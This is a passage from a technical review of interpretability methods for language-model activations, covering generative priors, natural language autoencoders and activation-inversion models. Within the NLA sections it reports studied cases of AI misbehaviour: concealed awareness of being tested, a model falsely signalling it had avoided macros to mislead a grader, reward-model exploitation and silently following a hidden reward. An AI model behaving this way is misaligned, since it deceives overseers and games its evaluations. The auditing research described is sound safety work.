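The noise level sets the capacity of this bottleneck, much as beta does in a VAE. If a number has variance 1, its noisy copy can carry at most

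½ log₂(1 + (1 − t)²/t²) bits

of information about it. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, the limit is about 13,000 bits at t = 0.1, 2,048 bits at t = 0.5 and only 36 bits at t = 0.9. Real activations convey less than this because their numbers are correlated.

The noise first removes information along directions in which activations vary little, leaving those with wide variation visible. This bottleneck therefore has the same weakness as a small code trained on squared error.

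Luo and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations of every ordinary token with reconstructions and measuring how much worse the 8-billion-parameter model became at predicting the next token. Its loss rose by 0.0513 with the GLP and by 0.1976 with an existing SAE. If these losses are in nats, as is usual, the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by about 5% with the GLP and 18% with the SAE. The same GLP and SAE also worked on a version of the model trained to follow instructions, where the loss rose by 0.0860 and 0.2224 respectively.

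Luo and colleagues suggest that the SAE does worse because it gives up some accuracy to keep its code sparse, so its reconstructions are further from real activations. But the SAE's bottleneck may also carry less information. The SAE has 131,072 features. If it used 50 at a time, specifying which 50 would take about 640 bits, plus more for their strengths, whereas the noisy activation can carry up to 2,048 bits. They report this test at only one noise level, so we don't know how the GLP would compare at a capacity closer to the SAE's. The SAE also produces a short list of features that people can label, while a noisy activation is no easier to read than a clean one.

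### How realistic the samples are

People can't judge a generated activation by looking at it, so Luo and colleagues used the Fréchet distance, the measure behind the FID scores for images. It compares the means m and covariance matrices S of two sets of vectors:

distance = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. They used 50,000 activations in each set. Two sets of real activations also differ slightly by chance, so the distance between them provides a floor.

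| Compared with real activations | 1B language model | 8B language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other real activations (floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| GLP samples | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The GLP starts from pure noise and the SAE from real activations, so the comparison favours the SAE. The GLP still does better, though by much less on the larger model. After subtracting the floor, its distance is 18% of the SAE's on the small model and 77% on the large one. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) divides by the floor instead, to compare models of different widths. By that measure the two GLPs are about equally good, with distances 2.4 and 2.3 times the floor.

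A large Fréchet distance shows that something is wrong with a generator. But because the distance depends only on means and covariances, a small one doesn't show that the generator has learned more than PCA could find. Random draws from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real activations would score close to the floor and would probably beat every GLP, even though such a Gaussian has none of the nonlinear structure that the GLP is supposed to capture. Luo and colleagues don't report this baseline.

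They also plotted real and generated activations from the larger model along the first two principal components. With few denoising steps, the samples covered only part of the cloud of real activations, as expected, since a single step would put every sample at the mean. From about 20 steps, the two clouds were hard to tell apart, but even with 1,000 steps the Fréchet distance was 5.93, more than twice the floor.

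The plot shows only two of 4,096 directions, so a generator could get all the others wrong and the plot would look the same. Luo and colleagues report in an appendix that SAE reconstructions, which have a distance of 6.91, also look just like real activations in the same kind of plot. The plot is therefore useful for spotting a badly configured sampler, but not for distinguishing a good generator from a mediocre one.

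### What more computing power buys

Luo and colleagues trained GLPs of four sizes on the smaller language model and found that the loss followed

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 × C^(−0.169)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training vectors. The 0.52 is an estimated floor. Even a perfect model would have some error, because it can't separate an activation exactly from the noise.

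Halving the gap between the loss and its floor requires about 60 times as much computing, because the gap is proportional to C^(−0.169) and 2^(1/0.169) is about 60. The largest of the four GLPs used about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, for which the formula gives a loss of 0.76, or 0.24 above the floor. Sixty times as much computing would reduce the gap to 0.12, and another sixtyfold increase would reduce it to 0.06. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one graphics card, so the first sixtyfold increase would take the same card about 11 months.

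A model that predicted the velocity of each number in an activation from that number's noisy value alone, using the best linear formula, would have a loss of π/2, or about 1.57. The GLP's loss is much lower, so it has learned a lot about how the numbers vary together. The team doesn't report the loss of a Gaussian model with the full covariance matrix, so it's unclear how much of what the GLP learned goes beyond ordinary correlations.

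The scaling results do show that the loss is a useful guide. As the loss fell, the GLPs got better at the two tasks the team cared about, isolating concepts in single units and improving steering. Hinjos and Urcelay found a similar link between compute and loss for GLPs trained on a protein language model, which learns from sequences of amino acids instead of words.

### Concepts in single units

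A GLP has hidden units of its own, which Luo and colleagues call meta-neurons. To read them, the team adds a little noise to an activation and passes it through the GLP once. They looked for single units that could answer 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text is about a baseball player. For each question they shortlisted up to 512 units, chose the best one on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. They also trained classifiers on all the units together:

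| Source of the units | Best single unit, 1B | Best single unit, 8B | All units, 1B | All units, 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Residual stream | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Language model's feedforward units | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| GLP | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The best single units came from the GLP, which beat the SAE on both language models. It has 12 times as many units as the SAE on the small model but fewer on the large one (98,304 against 131,072), so its lead over the SAE isn't just due to having more units to choose from. The number of units could still explain part of its lead over the language model's own feedforward units, because the larger model has only 14,336 of them at that layer.

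The GLP's advantage over the language model disappears when all units are available. This is expected, because the GLP computes its units from the residual stream and can't add information about the text. It takes information that the language model spreads over many numbers and puts more of it into one.

Hinjos and Urcelay tested this explanation on proteins. They used 110 concepts from a database of annotated proteins, such as whether an amino acid belongs to a certain kind of structure. The best GLP units averaged an AUC of 0.903 on a small protein model and 0.932 on a larger one, compared with 0.845 and 0.872 for SAE features. On the small model, the GLP unit scored higher for 104 concepts, but combinations of up to 20 SAE features matched it on 94 of them. On the larger model, they matched it on 101 of 105. The SAE therefore contained nearly all of the same information, spread over several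 features.

A concept is easier to monitor when it is in one unit, but finding that unit requires labelled examples, so the concept has to be known in advance. Luo and colleagues looked at which texts activate the chosen units most strongly. For the unit that detects baseball players, with an AUC of 0.99, these were sentences about baseball. The best unit for detecting whether one sentence contradicts another had an AUC of 0.74. Its top texts included a remark that yellow is a lovely colour except when it is pollen on the driveway. That is a contrast within one person's opinion, so the unit may track something broader than contradiction.

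### Correcting steered activations

When a long steering vector pushes a language model's activations out of their normal range, the model's text becomes repetitive or incoherent. Luo and colleagues use the GLP to repair such activations. After adding the steering vector, they mix the activation with noise at t = 0.5, remove the noise in 20 steps and pass the repaired activation to the next layer. More noise allows a larger correction but removes more of the original activation, including part of the intended change.

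They tried this with steering vectors from SAE features, vectors meant to make the model's text positive, and vectors that gave the model an evil, flattering or fact-inventing persona. For each, they varied the steering strength and measured how strongly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. With the GLP, the model expressed the concept more strongly at the same level of fluency. The benefit was greatest when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation.

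When steered towards positive text, the model continued the phrase "as a young child" by repeating "I was a very good student". With the GLP and a stronger steering vector, it wrote about being fascinated by the story of a little girl. The two settings have the same fluency score, which is based on the probability the language model assigns to the text. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the score probably understates the improvement. The repair was limited in the persona examples, where the fluency score was 34 out of 100 with and without the GLP. The corrected text was more sinister but still rambling.

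Hinjos and Urcelay had mixed results when they used a GLP to correct a protein model's activations while steering proteins towards properties such as a higher electric charge. The correction made steering much more effective, and each corrected activation looked normal again by the GLP's own loss. That is a lenient test, since lowering this loss is roughly what the correction does. When the researchers fed the finished proteins back into the protein model, the activations were no more normal than those of proteins steered without correction. They blame the design process, which changed amino acids over 30 rounds and also left both groups with mediocre predicted folding.

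Luo and colleagues suggest that a high loss could flag unusual activations in general, but they haven't tested this. If it works, it would help detect strange activations that the two-number map of Pardo and colleagues can miss, because that map's encoder can place them in the middle of a normal cluster.

### One token, one layer and no context

Luo and colleagues name three limits of their approach. One is that the GLP models one token at a time, so it can't detect an abnormal combination of individually normal activations. For example, it wouldn't detect that half the tokens in a sentence had activations from an English text and half from a French one.

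The GLP also has no information about the context, so when noise hides a detail, it fills in whatever is common in the training data, even if the prompt makes something else more likely. The team thinks conditioning the GLP on the clean activation would reduce this loss of information.

Most experiments cover a single layer, but the team also trained one GLP on all 16 layers of the smaller language model. On the middle layer, its samples had a Fréchet distance of 0.66, compared with 0.55 for a GLP trained on that layer alone.

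*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses some of these limits by training a similar model on several layers and token positions, conditioned on a text description of the desired behaviour. To edit an activation, UniSteer runs the flow backwards part of the way towards noise under a description of the current behaviour, then forwards under a description of the new one. The backward run adds no random noise, so in principle the activation loses no information. On three small language models, UniSteer induced a requested persona more strongly than the four other steering methods tested, although on the largest model it led by only about one point out of 100.

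UniSteer can also help people inspect activations. It reconstructs an activation under several candidate descriptions and picks the description that gives the smallest error. On the largest model, it correctly classified 85% of texts as "toxic" or "non-toxic", compared with 77% for the best alternative. It can only choose among the descriptions it is given, whereas a natural language autoencoder writes its own.

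*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) conditions on the prompt's activations to forecast the average activation over the model's answer before the model starts writing it. He and Jiralerspong trained on 500,000 prompts with four answers each, because the same prompt can lead to different answers. Unlike Luo and colleagues, they compared their flow model with a Gaussian. The Gaussian's forecasts were slightly better on prompts like those in training and slightly worse on two other sets. Both methods overestimated how much the answers would vary, by 30% to 96%. The similar quality of the forecasts supports the suspicion that a Gaussian can be hard to beat, but it doesn't show whether this is true for Luo and colleagues' data, because averages over many tokens tend to look more Gaussian than individual activations do.

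Good steering may not require a model of normal activations. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains a flow to move activations so that the language model produces the desired text, without considering whether the activations are realistic. On a benchmark scored from 0 to 2, the flow scored 1.015 with a 2-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.762 for putting the request in the prompt. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the lead was much smaller, at 1.113 to 1.091.

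### Fitting a VAE without running the network

A GLP learns only from activations that occur in its training data. If an activation occurs once in ten billion tokens, there is a 90% chance that a sample of one billion tokens doesn't contain it. *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders* (Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson, 2024) explored a way to model activations without running any inputs through the network. The work comes from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that wanted to estimate the probability of rare events inside neural networks.

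Luo and colleagues assume little and need a billion samples. Christiano and colleagues need no samples but make strong assumptions. They assume that the activations entering a layer have the form

x = Bz + noise

where the entries of z are independent features, the matrix B gives each feature a direction, and the noise is Gaussian. The layer itself can be nonlinear in only one direction:

f(x) = Ax + w·ψ(u·Ax)

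where A is a matrix, u and w are vectors, and ψ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

They then fit a VAE to the layer's output. They can calculate its loss, rather than estimate it by averaging over recorded activations as usual, because each term depends on only a few weighted sums of the independent features, plus noise. The probability distribution of such a sum is the convolution of the distributions of its parts, which a computer can calculate quickly on a grid of values. For example, if ten independent features are each active 1% of the time, the calculation gives a probability of 10⁻²⁰ that all ten are active at once, an event too rare for any realistic amount of sampling to reveal.

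The paper's main theorem states that the running time of the whole calculation grows only polynomially with the number of features, the layer width and the fineness of the grid. The running time grows exponentially with the number of parameters the encoder uses to describe each feature, so that number has to be small. The fitted VAE has the same form as the assumed input, so one can use it as the input to the next layer and work through the network one layer at a time.

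The paper also proves that a common type of SAE is a special case of a VAE in which the encoder returns a single point instead of a distribution and the prior makes large feature values exponentially less likely. The KL term then becomes the SAE's penalty on active features, so the sparsity assumption that Luo and colleagues wanted to avoid is a choice of prior.

Christiano and colleagues present their result as a proof that such calculations are possible, with no experiments on real networks, and they list several obstacles. Features in real networks are unlikely to be independent. Each step can be nonlinear in only one direction, so a layer of 1,000 units takes about 1,000 steps, and errors would build up. The method can fail even on a layer that leaves its input unchanged, because the fitted VAE doesn't reproduce the input distribution exactly when two features have similar directions.

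The loss also gives hardly any weight to the rare events that motivated the work. If the VAE assigned a probability of 10⁻³⁰ to the event whose true probability is 10⁻²⁰, it would be wrong by a factor of ten billion, but the loss would rise by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ nats. Christiano and colleagues say that how to focus the model on the events that matter is one of the most important open questions in their work.

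## Natural language autoencoders: a bottleneck made of words

A GLP can generate or repair a language model's activations, but it doesn't make them easier to read. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, uses English text as its code. One language model, the verbaliser, describes an activation in a few short passages, and another, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The verbaliser works without a question, unlike the model that read Stable Diffusion's activations.

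### Training the two halves

Both halves start as copies of the studied model. The verbaliser reads a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, and the activation takes the place of one word in that prompt. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description inside a second fixed prompt, and a learned linear formula converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction. If the verbaliser writes the text z about the activation h, the loss is

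loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The team scales every activation to length 1 beforehand, so the NLA represents an activation's direction and ignores its size.

A plain copy of the studied model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it was never trained on such input. In early experiments, some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE rose. The team therefore begins with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking" about at each point. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The summaries are guesses, because Opus 4.5 sees only the text, not the activation.

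Reinforcement learning then improves the verbaliser by trial and error. In the team's NLAs for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and descriptions that lead to lower reconstruction error get a higher reward. Suppose four descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Training makes the first more likely, because its error is below the group's average of 0.3, and the last less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A KL penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style it had after the warm start.

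The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 graphics cards.

### How an NLA differs from a VAE

Like a VAE's encoder, the verbaliser defines a probability distribution over codes, and each description is a random draw from it. In a VAE, the draw can be written as μ + σε, which lets gradients pass through it. No such formula exists for choosing words, so the verbaliser has to learn from rewards.

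A VAE's KL term limits how much information the codes can carry about the input, whereas the NLA's KL penalty compares the current verbaliser with its earlier version when both receive the same activation. A description can therefore carry a lot of information about the activation without increasing the penalty. Its length sets the limit, which is 150 tokens in the NLAs released for open models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a text of that length could carry at most 150 × log₂ 100,000, or about 2,500 bits, and readable English carries far less.

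As in a plain autoencoder, nothing in the loss arranges an NLA's codes into a map.

### Chalnev's independent version

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method, cycle-consistent activation oracles. Chalnev used the open model Qwen3-8B, with a warm start on answering questions about activations and predicting nearby words.

The descriptions were usually specific enough to identify an activation. When Chalnev compared each reconstruction with 1,000 activations, the right one was the closest 95.7% of the time. But many descriptions got the details wrong, even when they had the right structure. In one example, Alice gave apples to Bob, but the description was about Sarah giving away marbles.

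On all six properties tested, simple linear classifiers applied directly to the activations were more accurate than a language model that read the descriptions. When the property was the language of the text, the classifier scored 99.5% and the language model scored 50.7%, which is about chance. Training on multilingual text raised the second figure to 78.5%.

### Tracing a fault to its training data

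Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the drink to champagne. In all five transcripts they examined, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

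The model seemed to be guessing the user's "real" native language. The team suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is good evidence for the method because the descriptions pointed to a fact about the training data that the team could check without the NLA.

In another case, the team rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then reused that answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how much a model's internal features contribute to its output, supported this account.

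### Editing a description to change the output

The team also used descriptions to change what the model wrote. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit, the word with which the model would end the next line. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the original activation:

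new h = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where Δ is the reconstruction from the edited text minus the reconstruction from the original, and α sets the strength.

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer already known to matter for planning rhymes.

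This experiment tests the reconstructor more than the original description. The vector Δ points from "rabbit" towards "mouse" whether or not the model was planning to write "rabbit", and adding it might simply make "mouse" more likely.

A second experiment partly avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number, but hidden instructions offered a reward for even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always chose an even number without mentioning the reward. The team edited the description to say that even numbers would be penalised. The resulting vector produced more odd answers than a random vector, although the edit hadn't named any number. The team takes this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker interpretation, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model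 responds as it would to a prompt containing the same words. The setting is also fragile, since the team couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

### Tests for hidden codes

To check whether the two halves had developed a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes reduced the FVE only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or shortening the text to two or three sentences caused larger drops, but these edits also remove information.

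The test results make it unlikely that the verbaliser uses a code based on word order or phrasing. The tests are much less able to detect a code made of false claims, because a paraphrase keeps the claims. If a verbaliser always wrote "marbles" for apples, the French translation would still mention marbles, and the reconstructor could recover the apples.

Dingeto found codes of this kind in all five standard training runs on small artificial tasks, where the true content of every activation was known. The reconstructor depended on particular false words. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of these false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. The false words therefore had a meaning that only the original pair shared. This hasn't been shown in a large NLA, but swapping the reconstructor would be a better test there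 than paraphrasing.

### Measuring unspoken awareness of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it as a test, because the model may then behave differently. Some models say they suspect a test, but others might suspect one without saying so. To measure this awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had a language model grade whether the NLA's description of each token showed awareness of being tested. They counted a response as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions did.

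By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate was under 1% for real conversations on Anthropic's website.

A response counts as aware if the grader flags any one of its 50 descriptions, so the measure is sensitive to grading errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of responses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would count as aware. The team treated the 4% they found in real coding sessions as a rough noise level. Sampling can also miss awareness. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested, because the 50 sampled tokens seldom included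 that part of a long response.

The measure moved as expected in two further experiments. It fell or stayed level on all 11 evaluations when the team rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. In the second experiment, it rose when they steered the model towards awareness of testing and fell when they steered it away.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but argues that this state need not be a belief about being tested. It could represent how artificial a prompt sounds, or the format of a benchmark. The steering experiment is harder to explain this way, because its vectors came from comparing a prompt that announced a test with a similar one that didn't. But the experiment mainly shows that the verbaliser can detect a signal that researchers have added or reduced.

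### Use in audits

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one training transcript, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a variable indicating that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned.

The team also ran a controlled test on a version of Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model had learned about these flaws from fictional research documents, and as a result it did odd things such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind this behaviour. According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability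 tools. In both cases, the auditor had no access to the model's training data.

The NLA's verbaliser began as a copy of the model under audit, so it had learned from the same fictional documents. It may have produced the motive from that training rather than from the activation. This might not matter to an auditor, who learns the motive either way, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the descriptions reflect what an activation contains.

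Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a test that avoids this problem. They fine-tuned copies of four open models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it, then tested the copies with the verbalisers Anthropic had released for the original models. The verbalisers named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

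The secret-word test also addresses a common objection to such methods, that a model reading activations may just work out the nearby text and paraphrase it. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion. The test's prompts were identical for all three words and contained none of them. At positions in this shared text, the verbalisers named the right word 12% to 25% of the time and either of the others at most 2.8% of the time, so the difference must have come from the activations.

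Anthropic's NLAs generate about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical for auditors to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Torrielli and colleagues therefore used 4.7 million descriptions to study which positions are worth describing. They ranked positions by the structure of the chat, such as whether a token belonged to the user's message or the model's reply. On three of four datasets, describing the top 5% of positions achieved 95.8% of the success rate of describing every position. Success meant producing at least one description of the threat, such as a hidden instruction, so an auditor who wants a full account would need more descriptions.

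### Confabulation

NLAs often confabulate, or invent details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims against the texts the model had been reading. Claims about a text's theme were true 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about named people, places and other entities, and 24% for claims about details such as quotations.

Most false claims were still related to the text. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The team therefore recommends reading descriptions for recurring themes.

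All these checks concern the input text. Nobody can directly check a claim about what the model believes or intends, and it's unclear whether such claims are as reliable as claims about themes or as unreliable as claims about details.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Not all of these claims are errors, since the unsupported ones would presumably include correct claims about what the model was about to write, such as the planned rhyme. But one description gave three wrong names for a singer whose real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell, was in the source passage.

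The descriptions were nevertheless informative. A language model that read only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options 97% to 99% of the time. One reason may be that knowing the general subject is enough to pick the right option. Dingeto changed individual claims in the released NLA's descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B and found that only about 2% of specific claims noticeably affected the reconstruction. The test missed some claims that mattered, so the true figure is higher. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it.

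The FVE's baseline, the average activation over a wide range of text, is also easy to beat. Torrielli and colleagues cite a test of NLAs on mathematics problems that used a harder baseline. One part of the test used versions of a single problem that differed only in the price of a can of soup. For all three open models tested, the average activation over these versions was closer to the true activation than the NLA's reconstruction was.

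### Starting from false descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though true claims help the reconstructor more. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models, false or unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose.

They also cite an experiment from the summer of 2026 that tested how much depends on the warm start. Using Anthropic's released code and Qwen2.5-7B, the experimenters trained one NLA on ordinary summaries. For another, they asked Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the two NLAs' claims about 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit where a claim was partly true:

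| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Over 99% of the claims from the NLA that started from false summaries were false, yet it reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA. A good FVE is therefore very weak evidence that the claims are true. In the ordinary NLA, reinforcement learning raised the FVE by 0.09 while the share of true claims fell by nearly two-thirds.

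Reinforcement learning did remove text that didn't help the reconstructor, though false claims remain if the reconstructor can use them. In another run, every summary ended with a declaration that Carthage must be destroyed. That sentence took up space without helping the reconstructor, and it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps.

The experimenters suggest two ways in which false descriptions could produce good reconstructions. First, a few true details may supply most of the information the reconstructor needs. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to state only falsehoods. Another NLA, trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which covers the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may follow a pattern. If Claude invents different falsehoods for different kinds of text, the reconstructor can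 learn to infer the kind of text from them, as in Dingeto's artificial tasks.

The experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration. The experimenters say their results, if they hold at larger scale, cast doubt on the usefulness of NLAs. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made true claims much more often, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. NLAs for larger models may therefore make true claims more often, but we can't judge that from their FVE.

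The results also don't undermine the best evidence for NLAs. Descriptions full of false details still pointed to the faulty training data and the secret words, both of which the researchers could check independently.

### Rewarding more than the best single guess

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstructor, which has to return a single activation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the verbaliser correctly describes it as pointing left or right. The average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four directions, so the description doesn't improve the reconstructor's best single guess, and the verbaliser gets no extra reward for it.

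Their alternative, Flow-NLA, replaces the reconstructor with a model similar to a GLP. This model receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies about halfway between up and right, and the description rules out up, the model can move the copy towards right. Flow-NLA therefore rewards the verbaliser for useful information that the ordinary method does not reward.

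On three open models, 61% to 73% of the claims in Flow-NLA's descriptions were contradicted or unsupported, compared with 78% to 84% with the ordinary method. The two methods' descriptions were about equally useful for answering questions about the text. Flow-NLA is a clear improvement, but most of its claims still lacked support, and the new reward does not require claims to be true.

### Example texts that anyone can check

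Another way to explain an activation is to produce a text that causes it. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a language model to do this and call it a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM). It receives a direction v in the residual stream and writes a short text x. The score is

s(v, x) = the highest cos(v, h) over the tokens of x

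where h is the studied model's activation at each token. The activation atlas did something similar with images.

Training starts with pairs of activations and the texts that produced them, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the score directly. The method needs no summaries from another model and no learned reconstructor. Anyone can check an example by running the studied model on it once, but there is no comparable test for a sentence from an NLA.

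The team used Qwen3.6-27B and subtracted the average activation before measuring cosine similarity, since all activations share a large common part. Generating one text for each activation gave an average similarity of 0.80, and keeping the best of 64 raised it to 0.87. NLA descriptions scored 0.64 to 0.74 on the same measure, and the best passages from a corpus of 10 million tokens scored 0.60. The MAEM's lead over the NLA is unsurprising, because only the MAEM was trained to maximise this similarity. The comparison with the corpus is more useful. Each doubling of the corpus raised its score by only about 0.025, so reaching 0.80 would take roughly 250 times as much text if the trend continued.

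They then tested whether the examples help a reader identify what a direction represents. A language model had to match each steering vector to one of ten concepts, using eight texts. It was right 95.8% of the time with MAEM texts, 92.8% with NLA descriptions and 61.4% with corpus passages. On vectors for personality traits, it was right 85.7% of the time with NLA descriptions and 83.7% with MAEM texts. Neither difference between the MAEM and the NLA was statistically significant, but the MAEM texts were a quarter as long as the NLA descriptions.

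NLAs were better than the MAEM at naming ideas that a text implies without stating. For example, one passage implied war by describing a telegram, a ration book and a missing photograph. The NLA named the implied idea in 48.0% of 102 such passages, and the MAEM in 28.4%. For factual questions with an unstated intermediate step, the figures were 81.5% and 50.0%.

The MAEM also has gaps in what it can express. The best of eight texts activated 89% of 512 SAE features, but 6.5% stayed inactive even with 64 texts. The failures were concentrated among rare features and those that depend on position, such as a place in a list or table.

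MAEM's examples for a given feature also tend to resemble one another, which can lead a reader to interpret the feature too narrowly. Descriptions that a language model wrote from MAEM examples covered only 38% of the new passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus passages.

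## What low-dimensional views of activations leave out or distort

Moving an activation closer to some of its neighbours on a low-dimensional map usually moves it away from others, so errors on the map are harder to separate than errors in a text description, which can get one claim wrong and the next one right. Several of the map's errors follow from geometry or the training loss, so better training doesn't remove them.

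### Distances that don't fit on a page

At most three points on a page can all be the same distance apart, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. With four points, the distances are most nearly equal in a square, whose diagonals are √2, or about 1.41, times as long as its sides. In three dimensions, four points can be equally far apart at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and in general n equally distant points need n − 1 dimensions.

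The distortion grows with the number of points. Suppose that n points on a page are all at least d and at most D apart. Draw a circle of diameter d around each one. The circles don't overlap, and together they fit in a shape at most D + d across. No shape of that width has a larger area than a circle, so

n × πd²/4 ≤ π(D + d)²/4, which gives D/d ≥ √n − 1

If 10,000 activations are equally far apart in the original space, the longest distance between them on a two-dimensional map is at least 99 times the shortest.

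Real data contain many small groups of equally distant points. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) found about 2.5 million groups of three to eight equally distant cells in measurements of gene activity in mouse embryo cells. The cells were close together in some groups and far apart in others, but both kinds of group looked the same on a UMAP plot.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives a number of dimensions that is always enough to keep distances approximately right. In one common form, a linear projection to

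k = 8 ln n / ε²

dimensions can keep every squared distance among n points within a fraction ε of its true value. For 10,000 points and an error of 20%, k is 1,842. Doubling the number of points adds only 139 dimensions, but halving the error raises k to 7,368. Chari and Pachter give 1,842 as a minimum, which is too strong, since points that already lie on a plane need only two dimensions. But the worst datasets do need a number that grows with the logarithm of n, so no method can make two dimensions enough in general. For an activation of 768 numbers, the formula promises no reduction at all.

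### Keeping only the neighbours

Users of t-SNE and UMAP may not need accurate distances, only a map that keeps neighbours together. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) studies whether this weaker goal is possible. In its simplest version, neighbours must be less than some distance r apart on the map, and all other pairs at least r apart.

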